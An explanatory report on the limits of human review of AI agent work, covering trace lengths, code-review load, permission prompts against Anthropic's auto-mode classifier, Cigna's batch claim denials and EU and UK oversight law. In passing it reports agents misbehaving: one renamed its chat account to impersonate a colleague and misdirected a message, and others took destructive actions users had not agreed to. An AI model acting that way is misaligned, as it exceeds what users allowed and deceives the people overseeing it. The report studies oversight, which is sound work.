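# How much of an AI agent workflow a human can meaningfully review

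## How much agent work can one person read and supervise?

Reading speed sets the first limit. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. It found no evidence of an intermediate speed between reading a text and scanning it for something, so a reviewer who goes through an agent's work much faster than these rates is no longer reading it in the ordinary sense. A trace (the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results) probably takes longer to read with understanding than prose does, because it is full of code, file listings and error output.

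### Traces against reading speed

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending-machine business for up to 2,000 messages, and most runs consumed around 25 million tokens. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so even 20 million tokens come to about 15 million words. Reading that many words at 238 words a minute would take roughly 1,050 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. At 300 words a minute, it would still take 833 hours.

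The arithmetic is right, but those 20 million tokens are mostly repeated text. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding software resends the recent history at every step, up to the last 30,000 tokens in Vending-Bench. If half of the 2,000 messages came from the model, a thousand calls at 30,000 tokens each would make 30 million, more than the full 20 million. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) calls this count "cumulative tokens" and mentions coding sessions of up to 100 million. The count is a sensible measure of how much computing a run uses, but it is only a very loose upper limit on what a person would have to read.

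*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how loosely cumulative token counts measure what a person would have to read. It tested 13 combinations of model and agent software on 20 large programming tasks, such as porting Kubernetes to another language, with time limits of two to ten hours. The runs averaged 27.2 million cumulative tokens, with a median of 7.6 million and a maximum of 877.4 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of this, or roughly 145,000 tokens for the average run. A person could read that in seven or eight hours, instead of 1,400 for the full count. Reading each tool result once would add to that time.

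Other 2026 datasets allow a fairer estimate. In *Interlock* (2026), 32,370 completed runs on long tasks average 84,293 tokens of recorded content and 42 tool calls. *IdeaTrail* (2026) contains 1,170 traces of agents developing research ideas, with about 79,000 tokens of message text each. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of office work on a computer desktop, counts only the tokens the models write. Claude Opus 4.8, the most successful model, wrote about 225,000 tokens per task, and GPT-5.5 wrote about 37,000.

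| Text counted | Tokens | Hours to read once |
|---|---|---|
| Backlund and Petersson, cumulative, rounded down | 20,000,000 | 1,050 |
| Desai and colleagues, median run, cumulative | 7,600,000 | 400 |
| Desai and colleagues, average run, model-written text only | 145,000 | 7.6 |
| *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8, model-written text only | 225,000 | 11.8 |
| *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5, model-written text only | 37,000 | 1.9 |
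| *Interlock*, average trace | 84,293 | 4.4 |
| *Interlock*, 95th percentile | 171,549 | 9.0 |
| *IdeaTrail*, average trace | 79,000 | 4.1 |

So reading the trace of a long task once mostly takes between half a working day and a day and a half, without checking anything. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) dropped seven traces longer than 200,000 characters while collecting failed runs to annotate for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". At six characters to a word, counting the space, 200,000 characters are about 33,000 words, which take about two hours and twenty minutes to read. A trace of that length is not long by the standard of the table, since the average Interlock trace has around 337,000 characters at the usual four characters to a token.

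Everyday sessions can be shorter. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions of real developers with coding agents, which averaged about 61 tool calls. Typical coding benchmarks run to about 75 turns and the successor to Vending-Bench to about 2,000, according to slides from the 2026 World's Fair run by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026). But people also run many sessions. According to the AI company Anthropic, users of its coding agent Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A person could read only four or five average Interlock traces in that time.

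### Careful inspection, and a company that doubled its output

Checking whether an agent's code is correct takes longer than reading a trace of what the agent did. Michael Fagan at IBM made a controlled pace part of formal code inspection in 1976. In 2009, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk tested how pace affects reviews, using records from a training programme in which programmers reviewed their own small programs. Reviews at 200 lines an hour (a little over three lines a minute) or slower worked well, catching more than half of the defects. Small programs written by people are only a rough guide to agent-written code, but reviewing someone else's code is unlikely to be faster than reviewing one's own.

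*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed at a mid-sized software firm when its output doubled. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told its engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each of them merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before it is merged. The firm paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they first used the tools, then subtracted the trend among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

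Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The study attributes a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI. It doesn't identify the cause of the rest, because that part of the increase affected all developers at once. Whatever the cause, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled, because total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5-fold. The median size of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

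If each developer carefully reviewed as much code as they wrote, at 200 lines an hour, review would have taken 21.2 × 35 / 200, or 3.7 hours a month, before the mandate and 44.3 × 61 / 200, or 13.5 hours, in April 2026. Both figures are too low because they use the median change size, and a few very large changes pull the average above it. Still, roughly two or three days of review a month looks feasible on paper.

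At the firm, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the same person's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers handled the extra load by approving more pull requests without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, and these trends describe one firm without isolating a cause.

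Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise, and developers who merged an AI-written change were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the following two weeks. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They have strong evidence that human review declined, but only weak evidence about whether this did harm.

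The study also gives some reason to doubt that agent-written code is easier to review. After adjustment for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, though they did not go through more rounds of review. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds. Neither analysis found that AI-written code took less effort to review.

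The human share is even smaller in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest. People took a recorded part in reviewing only about 16% of all the pull requests, although maintainers can look at a change without leaving a record.

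### How many agents one person can keep going

Research on robots has a formula for this. In the early 2000s Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed "fan-out" as a measure of how many robots one operator can handle, and Jacob Crandall and Mary Cummings later compared predictions from measures of this kind with the results of a user study. In its simple form:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

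Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to put it right again. While one robot works alone, the operator has time for NT/IT others, so the fan-out, the total number of robots one operator can handle, is NT/IT + 1. If an agent can work alone for 45 minutes and each check takes 15, the fan-out is 45/15 + 1 = 4, with each agent taking a quarter of the operator's time.

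Forty-five minutes is a generous assumption. The news site The Decoder reported Anthropic figures showing that the 99.9th percentile Claude Code turn, the time it works before returning to the user, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The median turn was about 45 seconds. With a 45-second turn and a one-minute check, the fan-out is 1.75, or fewer than two agents. Turns have probably lengthened since then.

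A worse problem with plugging in such figures is that running time is not neglect time. Wang and colleagues describe a trace from an agent in a simulated software company that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Instead, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited through 81 turns for an answer until the run ended after 22 minutes. The agent ran alone for that whole time, but an operator could safely have ignored it for only a small part of it.

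Four agents is also an upper limit that leaves the reviewer no slack. In practice, runs and checks vary in length, so an agent sometimes has to wait while the reviewer checks another, and the reviewer sits idle when no agent is ready. That lost time can't be recovered. The table uses a standard queueing model with one reviewer. Run times and check times are random (exponentially distributed), with averages of 45 and 15 minutes, and each agent stops after a run until the reviewer has dealt with it.

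| Agents | Reviewer busy | Checks completed per hour | Average wait before a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 1.9 | 4 min |
| 4 | 79% | 3.2 | 16 min |
| 6 | 95% | 3.8 | 35 min |
| 8 | 99% | 4.0 | 61 min |

Doubling the number of agents from four to eight increases throughput by 25% and raises the average wait from 15 minutes to an hour.

These agents stop while they wait, which limits the queue, but pull requests keep arriving however long the queue gets. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the length of a check, where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. For 15-minute checks, the average wait is 15 minutes when the reviewer is 50% busy, an hour at 80%, two and a quarter hours at 90%, and four and three-quarter hours at 95%. The reviewer can clear a backlog only in spare time, so when they are almost fully busy, halving that spare time roughly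 doubles the wait.

At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The firm's overall completion times recovered, but only because more and more changes bypassed human review.

Switching between tasks further reduces the number of agents one person can supervise. The formula allows only 15 minutes for each check, but a reviewer who returns to an agent after 45 minutes must first recall the task and how far the agent had got. If this takes five minutes, the fan-out falls to 45/20 + 1 = 3.25, and if it takes ten, to 2.8. Cummings and her colleagues made a similar correction for drone operators, counting the time a vehicle waits for the operator to notice or attend to it as part of the interaction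 time.

### More agents under one reviewer

An orchestrator is a model that divides a task among other agents, called subagents, and combines their results, so the person deals with one agent instead of ten. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) doubt that this solves the supervision problem. They use the term "oversight saturation" for the state in which agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow, and point out that activity compounds with the number of agents. Saturation can begin well before any particular failure gets through, so nobody notices it.

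The fan-out formula also doesn't account for how much of the work the reviewer sees. If an orchestrator has ten subagents, and each leaves a trace of average Interlock length, the ten traces would take 44 hours to read. A 15-minute check allows 90 seconds per trace, enough to read about 360 of its 63,000 words. If the orchestrator runs for 45 minutes at a time, the formula still gives a fan-out of four orchestrators per person, and so forty subagents. If the reviewer had to read even one agent's trace in full, the interaction time would be 266 minutes and the fan-out would drop to 1.17.

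The volume of agent work is only part of what makes it hard to review. Reid and colleagues note that in a multi-agent system, the planning and exchanges behind a decision are spread across several agents' contexts, so no single log contains all the reasoning. A reviewer could read every subagent's trace and still have to work out how one agent's mistaken assumption became an instruction to another.

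Their main remedy is a review budget, which sets a maximum load per person for each level of risk. The organisation also tracks how long items wait for approval and how much time reviewers spend on each one. When the load exceeds the budget, the system slows down, pauses low-priority agents or gets more reviewers. This gives up some of the speed that made the agents attractive, which may be why the firm in the pull-request study mostly moved its review to machines.

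### Does anyone need to read everything?

There is a good case for reading only part of a trace. Desai and colleagues found that between 4% and 32% of tool calls, depending on the agent software, repeated an earlier call in the same run. The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions, and only two of them, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. In the real sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, 1,148 of 355,942 tool calls (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as forced overwrites and recursive deletions. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for a person to look at them all. Developers already seem to review selectively. The same paper cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb.

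Someone still has to know which actions to look at. In the renamed-account run, a filter for forced overwrites and deletions would have missed both changes that mattered. Renaming an account is an ordinary administrative action, and a chat message asking for a repository looks harmless until the reader compares the recipient with the instructions. The filter would also have missed the 81 turns of waiting, because waiting makes no external change. A reviewer also can't rely on the agent's closing message to find the important actions, because in the real sessions it referred to about one action in eleven.

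So the objection removes the need for the 1,050 hours, and for most of the four hours too, but review then depends entirely on choosing the right passages. A reviewer with fifteen minutes can read about 3,600 words, or 6% of an average Interlock trace. If the error is visible in only one place and the reviewer picks passages at random, the chance of finding it is also about 6%. A reviewer who knew the instructions and had a list of the two external changes could have caught the misdirected message in a minute.

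## When does human approval become a formality?

One way to choose what a person sees is to have the agent stop and ask before every risky action. Until August 2026, Claude Code did this by default, showing the user a permission prompt before it ran a command or changed a file. Each prompt is a blocking checkpoint, a point where the work waits for a person's decision. This looks like close supervision because the prompt is short, the user can refuse, and no damage has happened yet.

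### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code users approve 97% of approval prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for a task, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many people click through prompts by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The approval rate can't show whether approval has become a formality. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objects to nothing else approves 99.9% of prompts, which is more than real users do. The 39% figure for rejected plans suggests that people read plans and argue with them, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes they find, because people can reject a plan simply because they want something different. Finding out whether approval protects anyone requires showing reviewers dangerous commands and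 counting how many they refuse.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a second AI model (the classifier) judges each proposed action instead of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

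The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the rest of the table is calculated from these figures.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
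| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person approve whatever the classifier let through would have added little. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so the classifier and testers together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better, but the study didn't test that.

The same figures indicate how far an approval should reassure anyone. By Bayes' rule,

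$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{approved})} = \frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{safe})} \times \frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})}$$

Approval is a pure formality when the reviewer is as likely to approve a dangerous command as a safe one, making the ratio of the two approval rates 1. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If people approve about 97% of safe ones, as Claude Code's users roughly do, the ratio is 0.864/0.97, or 0.89. A command with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous would still have a 0.89-in-1,000 chance after a person approved it. This estimate is rough because it combines approval rates from testers and ordinary users.

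Human approval was even less effective in long sessions. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, which brings the fraction to 0.98. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't give the size of each group or explain how it chose when the command appeared. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them faster from the start. The overall refusal rate of 13.6% is much closer to 17% than to 5%, so most testers probably saw the command fairly early, and the average overstates how well people review commands in long sessions.

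### Who ran the test, and on whom

Anthropic sells the automated alternative and benefits when people leave its agent running. It says business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Two outside firms, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, attacked the automated check, but neither tested people. The 13.6% figure therefore comes only from Anthropic's own account of a study it paid for.

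The testers were also reviewing code that wasn't theirs, and a developer whose own database is at risk would presumably look harder. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, while many real mistakes are subtle. If developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch about 41%. To match auto mode, they would have to catch more than six times as many.

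The comparison leaves out false alarms, where a reviewer stops a step that was fine, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills this gap. In tests, an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's employees. It also missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

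Those misses suggest that people may be better than the classifier at judging what a user has agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier has to guess what the user meant, which the user already knows. The tester study couldn't measure this advantage, because anyone could have refused the planted command without knowing what the project's owner intended. The 52 cases came partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people do catch some of them.

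### What users do when the prompts get in the way

Many Claude Code users had already turned off at least some approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is almost as permissive. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either used the mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Anthropic says the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping checks altogether.

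So for many people, the practical alternative to the automated check is no check. This strengthens the case for auto mode but complicates Anthropic's other comparison, which uses real sessions from May and June 2026.

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode using sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level.

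These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode causes more harm overall. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Then 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions contain serious harm, compared with 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode has the higher overall rate whenever the systems flag its sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic publishes neither flagging rate. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. And if some manual users had broad standing rules, which auto mode sets aside, some of their harmful commands ran without anyone seeing them first.

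The production figures are therefore weak evidence that auto mode reduces harm. The tester study is much stronger evidence that people who approve a long run of mostly harmless commands one at a time miss most of the dangerous ones. Neither result covers people who carefully examine a few important actions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it warned in its earlier post that auto mode is no "drop-in replacement for careful human review". But since 14 August, new sessions on the individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

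### Approving less and interrupting more

People who approve fewer actions may still be supervising in another way. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for the most experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop checking each action and instead step in when needed.

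That is plausible, but a less flattering explanation is also possible. Users who answer every prompt can object at the prompt and have little need to interrupt. Once the prompts are off, they can object only by interrupting, so some of the increase may be objections they would otherwise have made at a prompt. Anthropic adds that Claude Code's default settings asked for approval of each action, so some of the shift towards automatic approval may just be users adjusting the product to their preferences. The Decoder made less of the same results, with a heading that said experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and even these users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

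The study shows that a falling number of approvals is poor evidence that supervision has declined. It counts interruptions but not the mistakes each group missed, so it can't show that experienced users supervise better.

Interruption and approval also suit different errors. A command that deletes files may finish in under a second, before anyone watching could react, so only a check beforehand can stop it. The agent in the previous section, by contrast, waited 81 turns for an answer to a misdirected message. Approving its commands one by one would hardly have helped, because no single act of waiting looks wrong. Someone who glanced at the session every few minutes would have had a better chance of noticing that it was stuck.

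### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A Claude Code user who stops reading prompts mostly puts their own work at risk, but an organisation that lets approval become a formality may harm other people. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported such a case at the health insurer Cigna, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system checked whether each claim was for a test or treatment that the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off on such denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

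Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A person reading 238 words a minute would get through fewer than five words in that time. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took doctors about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of more than 70 full-time doctors for two months. Cigna would probably never have paid for that. Former executives said an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor examined the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying for a low-cost test was often cheaper. Batch approval made it worthwhile to reject claims that Cigna had been paying. When the company considered adding a nerve damage test to the list, it expected to reject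 more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously covered, saving about $2.4 million.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a refusal, so appeals were unlikely to correct many mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

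Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that PxDx speeds up payment, applies only after treatment, and is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". PxDx was much simpler than an AI agent, but how the system works makes little difference to whether a doctor examined the claim.

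In May 2023, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents, and ProPublica reported that several state and federal regulators were also examining PxDx. Patients sued in California that July. Cigna argued that its doctors did make the decisions, as its insurance plans promised. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that a promise that a medical director will decide can't mean that an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also accepted the argument that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision.

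At that stage the court had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so the order doesn't establish what the doctors did. Drozd also found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when the two sides filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers were still questioning witnesses. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

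### Can a rule requiring human oversight make things worse?

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, compared the assumptions behind 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The policies relied on people to catch the algorithms' errors, but the research suggested that people mostly can't do this reliably. Green concluded that the policies give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will check it, and when the system causes harm, that person gets the blame instead of the officials who chose it.

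His remedy is to move from human oversight to institutional oversight, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises. An agency would first have to justify using the system at all and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the decision. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once a human is involved.

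Cigna's case partly supports Green. A former official who helped conceive the programme said executives worried about a legal grey area and sent the idea to the company's lawyers, who said it was fine. The doctors' signatures let Cigna present the list's output as medical decisions for over a decade.

But the same rule later gave the patients a case. California law allows only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, so the patients could argue that Cigna broke the law because its doctors' approval was a formality. Without that requirement, they would have had to challenge the list itself, which is harder if most of its denials are correct. A rule that a company can satisfy with a signature may protect a bad system for years, but it can constrain the company once a court asks what the signature involved.

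Under institutional oversight, a committee that approves an agent before deployment can look at its average error rate and its access to other systems, but it can't stop an individual misdirected message later. Its approval can also become a formality if members don't read the file. Green's demand for evidence seems to be the strongest part of his proposal, and it applies to companies as much as to governments. If Anthropic had needed evidence that permission prompts worked before relying on them, a study like the one with 1,053 testers would have shown that they mostly didn't.

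### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act has the best-known rule on human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The rule would usually cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that writes ordinary business software.

The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context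 of use.

Article 14 sets no minimum review time, no limit on a reviewer's workload and no detection rate (the share of real errors that a reviewer catches). It comes closest to specifying an amount of checking for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from cameras, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Both could still confirm a wrong match if they each trust the machine, and EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

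None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were originally due to start in August 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a duty to train staff. Companies must take measures to help the people who operate AI systems learn about them, but no longer have to ensure that those people understand the systems well enough.

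The AI Act's duty concerning automation bias will be difficult to enforce. An inspector can check that a company warned its reviewers about over-reliance, but it is much harder to check that a reviewer was still aware of the danger at the fiftieth approval prompt. Awareness alone may not have prevented over-reliance. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much weight on providers and neglects design and working context as causes of the bias.

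Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are based "solely" on automated processing. A company could try to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything, so EU regulators' guidelines from the same year require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract.

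UK law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This wording is in the amended provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), which cover law enforcement, and the general rules use the same test. Both have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change replaced a general ban on significant automated decisions, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system. Its safeguards include the right to contest a decision or ask for a human to intervene.

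Those safeguards apply only if human involvement was not meaningful, which gives organisations a reason to describe a quick click as a real review. According to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, involvement is meaningful only if it is active and genuine, and the person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, for consultation in March 2026.

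In practice, organisations often fall short of even this test. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's own *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

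Authority and timing are the easiest parts of the test to document, and Claude Code's prompts already satisfied both. All 1,053 testers could refuse the command before it appeared to run, but 910 approved it. An organisation that wants to show that its reviewers are genuinely involved would need evidence of what they catch, for instance from errors it plants among the real cases.

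## How often do reviewers find mistakes in finished agent work?

In several experiments from 2026, people reviewed finished AI work that contained known errors. They had minutes for each item and could open the evidence behind it. They did much better than the testers who approved dangerous commands, but they still missed about half of the errors.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that browses the web to answer questions and place orders. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with AI agents.

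### The aquarium tickets

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser, and read a log of its actions with screenshots. The hardest task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets.

Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days. Three participants spotted that. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state. Magentic-UI had prompted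 one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

The agent's assumption about residency seems to have depended on each website's layout. The aquarium makes visitors tick a box to claim the resident price, while the Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page. The agent consistently assumed that the family didn't qualify for the resident price at the aquarium but did at the museum. A reviewer who only checked the arithmetic would have missed both assumptions.

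Some people saw a problem and let it go, so the ten failures in twelve attempts weren't all missed mistakes. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and called that "probably good enough".

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

The second study separated finding errors from fixing them. Participants saw a finished answer and decided whether it was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. They could always read the full log, and the researchers also made a summary by hand in one of three styles. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short written justification with links to screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, followed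 by the assumptions the agent made.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. For wrong answers, the three percentages are 9, 12 and 15 out of only 23 judgements each. Each display also had its own questions, so a display with harder questions would look worse. People who answered "impossible to confirm" were marked correct on both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but on only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. People also spent longest with the specification, which may explain some of its lead.

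Six of the twelve participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked sensible. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

A sensible process is weak evidence of a correct answer because it mainly rules out missing steps. When an agent was asked for Yellowstone hikes recommended by at least three people with children, one participant caught an error by noticing that the agent never checked whether the people recommending them had children. But when an agent does the right step badly, for instance by misreading a page or failing to scroll down, the flowchart looks the same as for a correct run. The steps probably also match what the reviewer would have done, which makes the flowchart more convincing.

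A list of requirements directs attention to the answer instead. Participants especially liked the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. But some felt lost without the sequence of events, and they went back to the full log more often with the specification than with the other displays.

### A faster interface that caught no more errors

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the log, so that clicking a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

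Participants' accuracy rose from 73% with one interface to 77% with the other, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, so the whole improvement came from two fewer false alarms. With only 24 wrong answers to judge per interface, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%.

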